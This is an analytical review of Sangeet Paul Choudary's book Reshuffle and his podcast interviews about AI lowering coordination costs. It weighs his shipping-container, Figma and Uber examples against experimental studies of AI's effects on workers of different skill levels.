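# Sangeet Paul Choudary's interviews and podcast appearances on "Reshuffle" and AI

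## The book, the interviews and how the case is put to business audiences

Sangeet Paul Choudary is an Indian business strategist based in Dubai who became known for his work on digital platforms, businesses such as Uber and Airbnb that match buyers with sellers. He wrote *Platform Revolution* with Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne. He runs an advisory firm, Platformation Labs, and is a senior fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Sangeet Paul Choudary*, London Speaker Bureau's speaker-booking page for him, *Platform Revolution* has sold more than 300,000 copies, and he has advised executives at more than 40 large companies, including Nestlé, ExxonMobil, Daimler and ING.

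*Reshuffle: Who Wins When AI Restacks the Knowledge Economy* was independently published as a 462-page paperback on 26 July 2025, according to Porchlight Books' *Reshuffle* (2025), a bookseller's listing. That November Thinkers50, an organisation that ranks management writers, gave Choudary its Strategy Award. Under the rules in Thinkers50's *Distinguished achievement awards*, the awards go to individual thinkers, and the 2025 entry names Choudary as "The Platform Thinker" without mentioning a book, although his publicity usually credits the prize to *Reshuffle*. He had also won the award in 2021, according to his Thinkers50 profile.

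The book's central claim is that AI first changes the basis on which firms compete, firms then reorganise to compete on the new terms, and the reorganisation changes jobs. Choudary told Adam Job in BCG Henderson Institute's *Reshuffle with Sangeet Paul Choudary* that thinking about AI only in terms of one's own job "is missing the picture". He argues against judging AI by the existing tasks it speeds up or takes over. He thinks AI matters most because it lowers coordination cost, which is the cost of getting people, teams or firms to fit their work together, as distinct from the cost of producing or trading something. He supports this claim largely with historical parallels, above all the shipping container, and with the idea of "coordination without consensus", in which AI links parties who have never agreed on shared formats.

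### The appearances

Choudary tried out parts of the argument more than a year before the book. In Thriving on Overload's *Sangeet Paul Choudary and Ross Dawson debate AI* (2024), he and Dawson discussed whether AI would shrink the skill premium, the extra pay a worker earns for being more skilled than others. In upGrad Enterprise's *The GenAIrous Podcast*, online by September 2024, he told Srikanth Iyengar to judge any technology by the friction it removes. His examples were Google, which made searching easier, Airbnb, which made it easier to trust strangers, and generative AI, which makes it easier to manage knowledge.

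He then set out three ways a firm can keep a hold on a customer: a relationship, a workflow the customer depends on, or control of an important decision. AI first threatens control of the decision. In his example, a corporate travel agency charges a premium because it keeps trips within the client's travel rules. If an AI planner starts choosing the trips, the planner's supplier controls that decision and can then take over the workflow around it. He was therefore already making the claims about pay and competitive advantage by 2024, but neither conversation focused on coordination.

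Choudary began promoting the book itself three weeks before the paperback came out, speaking with the Wharton professor Kartik Hosanagar on *Creative Intelligence*. Over the following months he spoke to school leaders on Getting Smart (2025), to an audience with many investors on Infinite Loops (2025) and Macro Hive, and to general business listeners in unSILOed Podcast's *From Platforms to Engines* (2025). He spoke to executives in Krigsman's *Why Your AI Strategy Is Failing* (2025), the podcast release of CXOTalk episode 900, and in Section AI's *Are We Getting AI All Wrong?* (2025). The table gives lengths where the publisher provides them.

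| Date | Programme | Host | Audience | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2024 | Thriving on Overload | Ross Dawson | Professionals | 39:32 |
| 2024 | GenAIrous Podcast (upGrad Enterprise) | Srikanth Iyengar | Corporate learners | – |
| 3 July 2025 | Creative Intelligence | Hosanagar | Business school | 44:23 |
| August 2025 | BCG Henderson Institute | Adam Job | Strategists | over 25 min |
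| 17 September 2025 | Getting Smart | Tom Vander Ark | Educators | – |
| 18 September 2025 | Infinite Loops | Jim O'Shaughnessy | Investors, general | – |
| 23 October 2025 | unSILOed Podcast | Greg LaBlanc | General business | over 54 min |
| 14 November 2025 (live) | CXOTalk 900 | Krigsman | Executives | 58:46 |
| December 2025 | Macro Hive | – | Investors | – |
| December 2025 | Supercompanies (Section AI) | Greg Shove | Executives | 42:33 |

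Choudary also appeared on many smaller shows, including The Rethinking Work Show's *How AI Reshuffles The Knowledge Economy* (2025) in September and The Futurists' *The AI Reshuffle* (2025) in October. O'Shaughnessy brought him back to Infinite Loops in 2026. He also gave talks outside podcasts. Sidebar's *Reshuffle*, a live Zoom session held after the award, drew 290 people. The software company Salesforce offers a recording of another talk, *AI Transformation Blueprint*.

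### The pitch to executives

CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, the transcript of episode 900, contains the standard version of Choudary's case. He says that when executives tell him they need an AI strategy, they very often mean they want to work out what to do with AI. This approach takes the present business as given and looks for ways to make it cheaper or faster. He proposes two other questions instead: where do we play, and how do we win? The first is about whom the firm will compete with once AI is everywhere, and how it will create value and keep some of it. The second is about what will count as an advantage under those conditions.

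The two questions are common in strategy teaching, and Choudary returns to them across interviews. The Indian business publication Founding Fuel used them as the title of its piece *Where to Play and How to Win in the AI Era*. Choudary adds that a firm should answer them before choosing AI tools. He advises firms to picture their market about a year out, because too much changes in five, then place some bets on that picture, act, and revise as they learn. Any advantage from simply adopting AI disappears once rivals adopt the same thing. On the unSILOed Podcast he distinguished between treating AI as a tool, which a firm adds to its existing workflow, and treating it as an engine, around which the firm redesigns its workflow, organisation and business model.

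Maya Cunningham, a CXOTalk viewer, asked for an early sign that an organisation was making this shift. Choudary answered by comparing two teams. One draws its tasks on a whiteboard and looks for places where AI could turn ten days into three. The other, which is the one redesigning its work, asks why the sequence of tasks exists at all, because someone set it up to solve a problem for the wider organisation and AI may have removed that problem. He distrusts adoption quotas for the same reason: an order that every team must use AI to a set percentage will raise usage, but the people issuing it have probably not thought through why they want it.

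Barry Brunsman, another viewer, asked Choudary to explain coordination cost. Choudary distinguished three costs that affect any economic activity. When production costs fall, firms gain by making more. Lower transaction costs let them trade more widely through markets. Lower coordination costs lead to new ways of organising, with different workflows, a different division of labour, and changes in who decides and who gets rewarded for what. While most executives see AI as a way to lower production costs, Choudary sees it as a way to lower coordination costs, which is why he calls it infrastructure and expects more from it than savings.

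Choudary thinks the chief executive and the rest of the top team have to start rethinking the business, and the technology officers can then carry it out. Companies often tell him that a brilliant chief information officer or chief data officer will do the rethinking. He considers this a mistake because colleagues see such officers as suppliers of technology, few firms have encouraged them to think about strategy, and they lack the internal alliances to force a large change through. This seems slightly at odds with his answer to Cunningham, where he said that the process "cannot be top-down". The two views are consistent if the chief executive sets out a future position for the firm, and units and teams work out what it means for them and report back, which is roughly the sequence he described.

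Choudary gave the warning about vendors in reply to Greg Walters, who complained that most advice on implementing AI had not changed since 1990. Choudary agreed and blamed the vendors. He said many of them started in robotic process automation, software that repeats a clerk's routine steps on a computer, and now sell the same thing under a new name. He called a vendor who promises only to make tasks better, faster and cheaper "a big red flag", and advised firms to look for people who will rethink the business with them. The advice is reasonable, but it also suits Choudary, a strategic adviser, because it steers clients' budgets away from software installers and towards advisers like him.

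### The same case for other audiences

When executives hear the argument, it begins with competition, while other audiences tend to hear the part closest to their own work first.

With educators, Choudary focuses on the individual. Getting Smart's *Sangeet Paul Choudary on Reshuffle* centers on a progression from curiosity through knowledge and curation to judgment. Schools have concentrated on knowledge, which generative AI makes easy to obtain. Value therefore moves to asking the right question, choosing what to keep from the answers, and bearing the risk of acting on them. Vander Ark worried that students would skip the work and go straight to curating. Choudary replied that nobody can curate well without having gone through the whole cycle and lived with the results of earlier choices. He also granted that curation and judgment are much harder to assess than knowledge, which is a significant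 problem for schools. Asked whether schools should both adopt today's tools and imagine a different system, he said they should do both, and warned only against relying entirely on the tools.

Coordination needed explaining to this audience, and Vander Ark admitted that he was still grappling with it. Choudary described it as a trade-off familiar to managers. The more freedom a team has, the more meetings and documents everyone else needs to keep up with it. AI that holds a shared model of the organisation's knowledge might reduce that need. Vander Ark hoped that schools using different measures could likewise work together without first spending a year arguing over which to adopt.

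The case for investors came mostly from Jim O'Shaughnessy, the host of *AI and our System Reshuffle*. After reading the book, he told his team to look for fragmented industries where a coordinating system would sell. Choudary argued that AI lets small companies enter such industries without the cooperation of the large firms already there. This does not necessarily make those companies good investments.

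SHRM, the American association for human-resources professionals, presented the thesis to personnel managers as a matter of organisation design in a two-part interview. Its summary of the first part describes AI as "connective tissue" that links systems, people and workflows. Its summary of the second covers job design, the running of personnel departments and continuous learning. For bankers, Provoke.fm's *How AI Will Reshape the Global Knowledge Economy* stressed the ability to spot new constraints in risk, scarcity and coordination, and included Choudary's warning that AI will enlarge the economy but the gains will not be shared equally. Salesforce, which sells business software, concluded that companies should rethink workflows and not just run pilots.

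### The interviews as evidence

Choudary speaks at length in these conversations and says much the same to one host after another, which makes them good evidence of what he claims. They are weak evidence that the claims are true, and repeating an example does not make them stronger evidence. For instance, he gave Iyengar an example about the Internet of Things in 2024 and used it again when answering a CXOTalk viewer in November 2025.

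Most of the settings are promotional. London Speaker Bureau sells six Choudary keynotes, one of them called "The AI Reshuffle". CXOTalk placed an appeal to support its sponsor, Emeritus, which offers executive courses, above its announcement of episode 900. In the announcement, CXOTalk claimed that the faster a firm automates its separate functions, the slower the whole business becomes, as when marketing's AI outpaces sales, but Choudary does not make this argument in the published transcript. The hosts are also mostly admirers. Vander Ark, who had worked with Choudary some years earlier, said that *Reshuffle* should be "the new textbook for business education", and O'Shaughnessy called the thesis very compelling before Choudary had begun to explain it.

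O'Shaughnessy did probe, but his questions were about what follows if Choudary is right. He asked whether European regulation would get in the way, and whether systems that map a whole industry might lead to tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to. In answer to the first question, Choudary made the useful concession that coordination "always involves some kind of power" and that the AI-driven kind needs some regulation.

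CXOTalk's viewers mostly wanted definitions and instructions, but one of them, David Burrell, asked whether any study had compared the gains from doing existing tasks more efficiently with the gains from capabilities that did not exist before. Choudary named none. He said he was sure such studies existed, but that they are hard to conduct and yield trends, not exact numbers, because researchers can measure existing tasks but not a system that nobody has built yet. This is a fair point about measurement, but it leaves the book's central comparison, between speeding up tasks and reorganising around AI, without a number on either side. A firm that takes his advice is therefore making a bet, and Choudary himself tells firms to place bets and be willing to be wrong.

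Dawson, on Thriving on Overload, was the only host who openly disputed the evidence, objecting that not all studies find AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. Choudary called the points fair and replied that his claim was about technology in general, not about AI. Later in the episode, while discussing who gets to regroup tasks into jobs inside a firm, he volunteered that his ideas about workers' bargaining power there were "still hypotheses". Nineteen months later, on CXOTalk, he treated generative AI as a shift of a kind that comes once every 30 to 50 years and said this was no longer in question.

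Several transcripts are unreliable, so quotations from them need care. Infinite Loops labels its own as machine-generated. Getting Smart prints the book's subtitle as both "When AI Hacks" and "When AI Attacks" the knowledge economy, and repeats a long passage about TikTok, once under each speaker's name. In the transcript of the 2024 debate with Dawson, workers slip "from the gallon bucket to the labor bucket", where Choudary must have said "talent", not "gallon". CXOTalk's *Why Your AI Strategy Is Failing* (2025), the show notes for episode 900, gives *Reshuffle* an entirely different subtitle. In that episode's transcript, Choudary refers back to examples he has not yet given, so an editor has probably cut or reordered the conversation, and the printed order may differ from what viewers heard.

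## The case from history and from companies

Choudary thinks arguments about how clever AI is distract people from what it will do, so he wanted an example of a technology that changed the economy without having any intelligence. He chose the shipping container, which he says inspired the book. He told the story on CXOTalk and to Jim O'Shaughnessy in The OSVerse's *AI and our System Reshuffle (Ep. 282)*, an episode of Infinite Loops.

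### The shipping container

Before shipping containers, dock workers carried loose cargo on and off ships by hand. Ships waited a long time in port, and nobody could reliably predict when goods would arrive. Standard containers let cranes do the lifting, and dock workers lost their jobs. At this stage, the container looked like port automation.

The larger change came when the operators of ships, trains and trucks adopted one standard box and a single contract for the whole journey, which made shipping reliable from end to end. Until then, manufacturers had made their parts in-house or kept their suppliers close by because they could not count on deliveries from far away. Now they could split a product into components and have each one made wherever in the world suited them. Competition among component makers improved the components and then the products. Firms also needed less stock in reserve,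 so the middlemen who held it lost work, which few people would have predicted. Choudary calls such changes second-order effects, meaning the consequences of a technology's first and obvious effect. He thinks they matter more than the first effect, both for the container and for AI.

Choudary described three costs to Barry Brunsman: production, transaction and coordination. The shipping container is his example of a fall in coordination cost. He also links both the rise and the decline of the Rust Belt, America's old manufacturing region, to coordination cost.

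Choudary's categories overlap more than he allows. A carmaker that starts buying parts abroad is responding to cheaper transactions as well as to easier coordination. Applying the parallel to AI on CXOTalk, he compared costly, unreliable shipping with costly knowledge work. His example was the collapse in the cost of translating a document, which is a fall in production cost by his own scheme. The history of the container is a good reason to look for second-order effects after any large fall in cost, but it does not show that AI's main effect will be on coordination.

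He also gives the container nearly all the credit for globalisation, without citing trade figures. During the same decades, governments cut tariffs, better communications made distant suppliers easier to manage, and wages in much of Asia were far below American ones. Isolating the container's effect would require a comparison, such as one of trade between countries that built container ports early with trade between countries that built them late. The sequence Choudary describes is plausible, but he doesn't say how large each step was.

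### Coordination without consensus

The container worked because transport companies agreed on it, as Choudary himself says. He calls it the classic example of coordination with consensus. The story therefore cannot support his more original claim that AI can coordinate parties who have not agreed on anything. He argues for that claim separately, and he made the argument most fully to O'Shaughnessy.

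Independent firms have so far had two ways to work together. They can agree on a standard, but in a fragmented industry they seldom get beyond basic rules for sharing data, because each firm protects the part of the business that makes its profit. A standard can also shut out newcomers if they have to fight expensive lawsuits to enter the market, as Choudary says happened with mobile phones. The other way is for a company with market power, such as Apple, Google or Facebook, to control access to customers, so that everyone else has to follow its rules. This works when hundreds of millions of people want much the same thing, but it fails in construction or logistics, where several firms have power and the work is more complex.

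Construction is his main example of what AI adds. Architects, engineers and contractors join a project at different stages and use different software. The design is in a building model, the changes are in comments on PDFs, and the schedule is in a project plan. Older software could combine these only if everyone first agreed to record information in the same structured way. An AI system can interpret the files as they are and combine their information about the building into a single view of the project. Designers and contractors make decisions from that view and keep using their own tools.

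Choudary said start-ups were already doing this with files from Autodesk's drawing program, AutoCAD, and from Procore, which makes construction-management software. He thinks Autodesk would struggle to respond because it makes its money by connecting more tools to its products, while the start-ups tell customers to keep whatever tools they like.

When Tom Vander Ark had difficulty with the idea on Getting Smart, Choudary explained how it applies within a single organisation, where a shared model of what the organisation knows eases the trade-off between giving teams freedom and limiting the meetings needed to coordinate them. He thinks AI suits this because every AI system builds a model of some part of reality, uses it to make decisions, and supports action based on them. He pointed to the notes that Zoom and Otter produce from rambling meetings, and suggested doing the same with the emails,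 PDFs and calls that pass between companies. Vander Ark, who had watched organisations swing between centralising and decentralising, asked whether they could now have both high autonomy and high coordination. Choudary said they potentially could, if they deployed the technology well.

Meeting notes are good evidence that AI can turn messy information into structured information, but not that it can settle a conflict. If an architect moves a wall and the contractor wants more money for building it, an accurate shared view lets both of them see the problem sooner, but someone still has to decide who pays. Choudary himself says standards stall because firms protect their profits, and software that reads every format does not change that. He also named none of the construction start-ups and gave no figures for time or money saved. He told Vander Ark that the idea came from working through many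 AI implementations, which is relevant experience, but listeners can't check it. *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation* (Choudary, 2026) now describes the gain as lower "translation" costs between teams, tools and data, which fits his examples better.

O'Shaughnessy worried about how governments and established companies would affect the thesis. Choudary conceded that some regulation was needed, but said regulators had a reason to go easy because coordination without consensus helps small companies compete with large ones. He added that European industry had grown tired of lagging behind the United States and China, and was pushing for lighter rules than in 2015.

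O'Shaughnessy then pointed out that the photograph agency Getty Images was suing the AI company Stability AI over the use of its pictures, and that the film industry had once done all it could to stop VHS. Choudary accepted that incumbents usually respond this way, but argued that they cannot always copy a new design. Netflix had data on demand across the country and could serve each area from a national stock of DVDs, while Blockbuster relied on local stock and had more discs sitting idle. A newcomer with such an advantage may grow fast enough to raise money and lobby for rules in its favour. He expected cases like Getty's to move from court to court while the two sides privately worked out how to share the money, as he said Qualcomm and the phone makers had done.

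Both replies depend on the newcomer having plenty of money. Choudary acknowledged this about the lawsuits, which he expects to last when both sides are well funded. This is awkward for the argument he had just made to regulators, because he said the small firms it is supposed to help cannot afford to litigate. A construction start-up also needs to read its rivals' files, so a large supplier could seriously harm it by restricting file exports, without going to court.

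### Figma, TikTok and Shein

The company cases support another part of the thesis, that a firm gains more by building its business around a new technology than by adding the technology to its existing business. Choudary gives his fullest example in his newsletter essay *Figma*, which compares Figma, a design tool that runs in a web browser, with Adobe, which makes Photoshop and Illustrator.

Adobe moved to the cloud, replaced one-off licences with subscriptions and built what Choudary calls a very successful business. But the file was still the basic unit of work in its programs. A designer edited a file, saved it and sent it to the next person, and every round of changes produced another version to track and reconcile. Figma's basic unit is an element within the design, such as a button, an icon or a type style. The design exists only on Figma's servers, so several people can edit it at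 once and see each other's changes. If a designer alters a shared button, it changes everywhere it appears.

Choudary thinks this small technical difference changed who took part in design and who paid for it. Product managers, engineers and marketers could look at a live design and comment on it without waiting for a file. Speed in producing designs became less of an advantage, and companies had to think more about who could create, change or retire the shared components. Because the software now kept work consistent across the organisation, the money for it often came from higher levels of management. Other companies could also connect their tools to individual elements of a design. Choudary thinks it was impossible for Adobe to copy Figma while its own products were built around files.

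Dylan Field, Figma's co-founder and chief executive, gave his own account of the company's history in 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI*. It supports Choudary's view that the technology was important. Field and his co-founder, Evan Wallace, saw before almost anyone else that WebGL, a way of drawing complex graphics in a browser, could support serious software. They had collaboration in mind from the start.

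But Figma's founders began with a list of technologies that were changing, narrowed it to drones and WebGL, picked WebGL, and only later settled on design. Nearly all the designers they asked about collaboration said they did not want it. The first closed test version did not let people edit together, but after using Figma to design Figma, the founders decided they could not launch without that feature. This is close to the reverse of the order Choudary recommends to executives, which begins with where to play and how to win.

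Figma also looks less like a winner than it once did. Adobe agreed to buy it for $20 billion in 2022 but dropped the deal in late 2023 because regulators resisted it. Figma went public in 2025 and reached a valuation of $56.3 billion. By the time of the interview it was worth less than $10 billion, and Stratechery attributed much of the fall to investors' belief that Figma would lose out to AI. The fall weakens one piece of Choudary's evidence, the investor enthusiasm he cites at the start of the essay as a sign of how remarkable Figma's success was, but it doesn't undo his explanation of how Figma got past Adobe.

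Choudary uses TikTok and Shein to make the same argument. Facebook and Instagram filled a user's feed with posts from people the user followed. TikTok showed videos of under a minute, collected far more reactions per session, and used those reactions to choose videos even for users who followed nobody. Shein, the Chinese clothing company, spots small trends in online data, has partner factories make 50 to 100 of a design, and orders more of whatever sells.

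Choudary picked all of these companies after they had succeeded, which makes the rule look more reliable than it is. Judging the rule also requires knowing how many firms rebuilt themselves around a new technology and failed. He described some of these failures himself on CXOTalk, where he discussed start-ups that sold internet-connected devices below cost and hoped to make money from the data. They lost to established manufacturers, which gave the data services away to make their devices more valuable.

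Some cases point the other way. A reader commenting on the Figma essay pointed out that Microsoft added simultaneous editing to Office, kept the file as the unit of work, and still leads in office software. In Founding Fuel's *Power shifts and algorithms*, Choudary himself credits Microsoft with making Office more indispensable by adding AI across it, and says newer tools such as Notion struggle when they do not clearly beat Excel or Word at a particular job. He addresses the apparent conflict by asking whether a new technology strengthens or undermines the way an incumbent makes money. That question is sensible, but firms have to answer it before they know the outcome.

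None of the three companies is an example of coordination without consensus. Figma's customers coordinate by all working in Figma, and Shein's factories by making what Shein orders.

### Experiments on AI and specialists

On CXOTalk, Choudary conceded to David Burrell that the gains from new kinds of work are very hard to measure, and the host, Michael Krigsman, thought this was true by definition. It is true of forecasts, but once some firms have reorganised around AI and others have only added it, researchers can compare them, much as they could with shipping containers. They can also test parts of the idea in advance, such as whether AI helps people work across specialisms.

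The best-known test took place at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) reported results for 776 employees in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, and the later journal version covers 791. Managers had told the researchers that product development suffered because research and commercial staff had trouble finding time to meet and had different cultures. These are the kind of coordination problems Choudary has in mind.

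The researchers ran one-day online workshops in which employees developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. They randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Every pair had one research employee and one commercial employee. Expert judges scored the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The table compares each group's average score with that of people who worked alone without AI. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.

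| Condition | Gain in standard deviations | Approximate gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 6.3% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 9.6% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 10.2% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Among people working alone without AI, researchers leaned towards technical proposals and commercial employees towards commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared, and the more balanced proposals were no worse.

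This supports the idea that AI can carry knowledge across a boundary inside a firm. It is weaker support for the idea that AI helps people coordinate, because the clearest gains went to people who had no colleague to coordinate with. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers roughly estimate that 60% of the gain for people working alone came from AI standing in for a colleague. A firm might avoid many meetings this way, but it would do so by needing fewer people, not by helping many separate teams fit their work together.

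Pairs did have some advantages. Those with AI had about a 15% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, against 5.8% for people working alone without AI. Pairs without AI were the best at choosing among their own ideas, picking the strongest of their five about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for participants who had AI.

The experiment covered one company and one day, and both members of each pair worked in the same business unit, so it could not test what happens over months of revisions or between firms with different tools and conflicting interests. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and four of its employees co-wrote the paper, although the researchers registered their plan in advance. GPT-4 is an old model, so the sizes of the effects are probably out of date.

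A smaller experiment found a limit to how much AI could help people do another specialist's work. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, studied IG, a British online trading firm. Web analysts, who regularly write articles for the firm's site, took part alongside marketing specialists and a group of data scientists and software developers. Each person outlined an article and then wrote it, and the researchers randomly gave some of them AI. *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts*, a Harvard Business Review article about the experiment, reports 78 participants.

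With AI, all three groups produced outlines of similar quality. On the article itself, the marketing specialists caught up with the web analysts, but the technical staff did not. Bojinov, one of the researchers, explained why in a magazine piece, *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026). The technical staff treated the article like documentation. They cut passages that sounded like marketing, made the text too short to do well in search engines, and removed the lines asking readers to act. They made the AI's usable material worse because they did not know what the article was for.

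With 78 people spread over three groups, with and without AI, each combination had only about 13 people, so the finding that two groups performed equally well is tentative. Candelon and Bojinov also expect the limit to move as models improve. Still, the result points to a difficulty with the construction example. An AI system may accurately describe an engineer's drawing to a contractor, who may still remove something important because they lack the training to know why it is there. Someone who understands both jobs would have to check the decision, and paying that person is a coordination cost.

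## The case about workers, and the studies behind it

Choudary often begins discussing jobs by attacking the slogan "AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will". His criticism varies in harshness. In the subtitle of his April 2025 newsletter post, *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will'*, he granted that the slogan was true but dismissed it as "utterly useless". On CXOTalk that November, he called the slogan "grossly incorrect", while Founding Fuel's summary of its interview with him uses the word "insufficient".

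Each time, Choudary objects that people who hear the slogan conclude that learning to use AI will keep them safe, but everyone else will learn it too, and the job itself may stop being worth paying for. "Insufficient" is the fairest of the three verdicts, since he also tells people to learn the tools.

### Typists

Before word processors, correcting a document meant retyping pages, so an office saved money by employing someone who typed accurately. When word processors arrived, typists assumed they only had to learn the new machine. But it made corrections so easy that a bad typist no longer cost the office much money, and everyone began typing for themselves. The typist's job disappeared, even though people still type all day.

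Choudary uses the story to challenge the common distinction between automation, where a machine does a task instead of a person, and augmentation, where it helps the person do the task. Many people fear automation and welcome augmentation, but the word processor augmented typists and they still lost their jobs. On CXOTalk he said that AI complementing people's work is no indication of whether they will keep their pay or their control over the work. He advises workers to ask what problem their job exists to solve, and whether AI removes that problem.

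The story counts less against task-by-task analysis than Choudary thinks. Machines took over retyping corrected pages, though not typing first drafts. Anyone who had listed a typist's tasks and noticed how many hours went on retyping would have seen that the job was at risk. But they would not have learned from the list that managers would start typing their own letters, and that part of the story does support him.

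### Google Maps, Uber and pay

Choudary's other main example, besides the typists who lost their jobs, is London taxi drivers, who keep theirs but earn less. They spent years memorising the city's streets. One angrily told Jim O'Shaughnessy that a youngster who had never studied London could now take a passenger to the same place.

Choudary's earlier post *Slow-burn AI* explains how this reduced drivers' pay. Google Maps gave newcomers the navigation skills that had set experienced drivers apart. More people could then drive for a living, and the competition made it harder to charge extra for experience. Uber brought these drivers into one market and set the fares itself. It also assigned the rides, so drivers had to accept trips without knowing the destination and keep up their acceptance rates.

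Choudary describes the result as a division between people above and below the algorithm. Uber's data scientists are above it because they design the system that assigns work and sets pay. The drivers are below it, and the system can replace one with another. Keen On America's summary of its interview with him presents this as a new class divide, more important than the one between capital and labour.

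He expects AI to do the same to office work by absorbing tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down. His example on CXOTalk came from Hui Yi Li, a viewer who worked in online advertising. Skilled people in that field had spent years training advertising algorithms by working alongside them. The algorithms gradually took over deciding how to allot the work, and the work left for people was worth less.

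Most steps in the Uber story, though, depend on Uber rather than Google Maps. Uber had a large share of the market, set the price and controlled access to customers. An accountant whose colleagues all get better with AI still negotiates with an employer, and can leave for another one. Choudary told O'Shaughnessy that his argument was not about marketplaces or contractors, only about work becoming standardised enough to make workers interchangeable. But interchangeable workers can still earn decent money if employers are short of them. To predict a fall in pay, he also needs to explain why employers will have more bargaining power, and *Slow-burn AI* attributes that power to the platform.

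The line between the two groups is also unclear. On CXOTalk, the people above the algorithm are those who build, train or improve it. *Do you work above or below the algorithm?*, a blog post about the book by the consultancy Digital Leadership Associates, also includes workers who use algorithms to get much better results. If the book includes them too, the advice to get above the algorithm comes close to the slogan Choudary rejects.

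### The studies he has in mind

Choudary told both O'Shaughnessy and CXOTalk's viewers that many studies show AI helping less skilled workers most, but he named none of them. In *Slow-burn AI* he describes one, a Harvard experiment with management consultants, and mentions similar work on customer-service agents, law students and writers, which is enough detail to identify the likely studies.

The customer-service study is almost certainly *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It covers 5,172 support agents for a large company that sells business software. The company gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Agents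 with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. In their 2023 draft, the researchers put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that weaker agents began to write more like strong ones, which suggests that the software was passing on the best agents' habits. This is good evidence for Choudary's idea that AI absorbs know-how and makes it available to everyone. But the agents also learned from the software, so they were not being hollowed out in the way Choudary describes. During software outages, those who had used the assistant still worked faster than before they got it. Law students in a later trial likewise did better without AI after using it early in their work, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers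 Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the consultant experiment, which involved 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did an assessment task without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them GPT-4 for a second task. For about half the consultants, this task was developing a product, which had 18 parts and suited GPT-4 well. In that group, those with GPT-4 produced work of about 32% higher quality than those without it.

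Choudary cites the 2023 draft, in which consultants in the lower half of the first assessment improved by 43% with AI and those in the upper half by 17%. The published figures are 31% and 11%, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Both pairs of figures compare performance on one task with performance on a different, later one. People who do badly on a first test partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next, so the lower half would probably have caught up a little even without AI.

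The experiment on writers is probably the one by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, published in *Science* in 2023. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise it, participants with ChatGPT finished professional writing tasks faster, and the less skilled ones accounted for most of the improvement.

Choi and Schwarcz's *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2023) has the most extreme result. Students took law exams with and without GPT-4. With it, those at the bottom of the class did far better, while those at the top did worse. The study had only 48 students, according to Legal Cheek's *High flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* (2023).

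| Study | Less skilled | More skilled | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | +30% | Little change | Problems resolved per hour |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | +31% | +11% | Graded quality |
| Choi and Schwarcz | +45% | −20% | Exam results, as Legal Cheek reported them |

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* followed up with a randomised trial on realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained the most.

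Studies have had mixed results, an objection Ross Dawson raised in 2024. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, in which strong performers benefited from AI's advice and weak ones tended to do worse after following it. Skill may have mattered more there because a business owner has to choose which advice to act on, while a support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific question.

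All these experiments used models that are now old, so the sizes of the effects are out of date, and the pattern may be too. In *Slow-burn AI*, Choudary acknowledges that AI could evolve to favour highly skilled workers, or that such workers could find new uses for it.

### A narrower gap and a reversed one

Choudary described the research differently in the two interviews. In The OSVerse's transcript of Infinite Loops, he says that less skilled workers "get a bigger delta", meaning they improve more. On CXOTalk two months later, he said that less skilled workers with AI deliver "better, much better output than higher-skilled workers" who also have it.

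Suppose a novice produces 10 units of work a day and a veteran produces 20. With AI, the novice produces 14 and the veteran 21. The novice has improved by 40% and the veteran by only 5%, so the first description is correct. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 units to 7. But the veteran still produces 50% more than the novice, so the second description is wrong. It would be true only if the novice produced more than 21 units.

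The consultant experiment, which Choudary knows best, does not support the stronger version. In *Slow-burn AI* he writes that the better consultants still led by 4% after both groups got AI. The law exams come closest to supporting it, because the top students got worse and the bottom students improved, but that alone does not show that the two groups changed places. Choudary probably misspoke on CXOTalk, because he immediately added that AI has a flattening effect and leaves less of a difference between workers, which fits the version he gave O'Shaughnessy.

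Even the accurate version is about output, while his conclusion is about pay. If the novice and the veteran both earn a fixed amount per unit, AI raises the novice's pay by 40% and the veteran's by 5%, so the veteran's advantage shrinks but both earn more. If the extra output then lowers the rate per unit by a fifth, the veteran earns 16% less than before AI and the novice still earns 12% more. The outcome depends on how much more work customers want and how easily the employer can replace people.

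The customer-service study cannot settle this because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, on the company's overall demand for workers or on the skills of the people it hired. They point out that a company might respond by hiring more novices or developing AI that replaces them. Customers can also share in the gain. In the field experiment reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba replied faster with AI and wrote more of each conversation, while customers had to write less.

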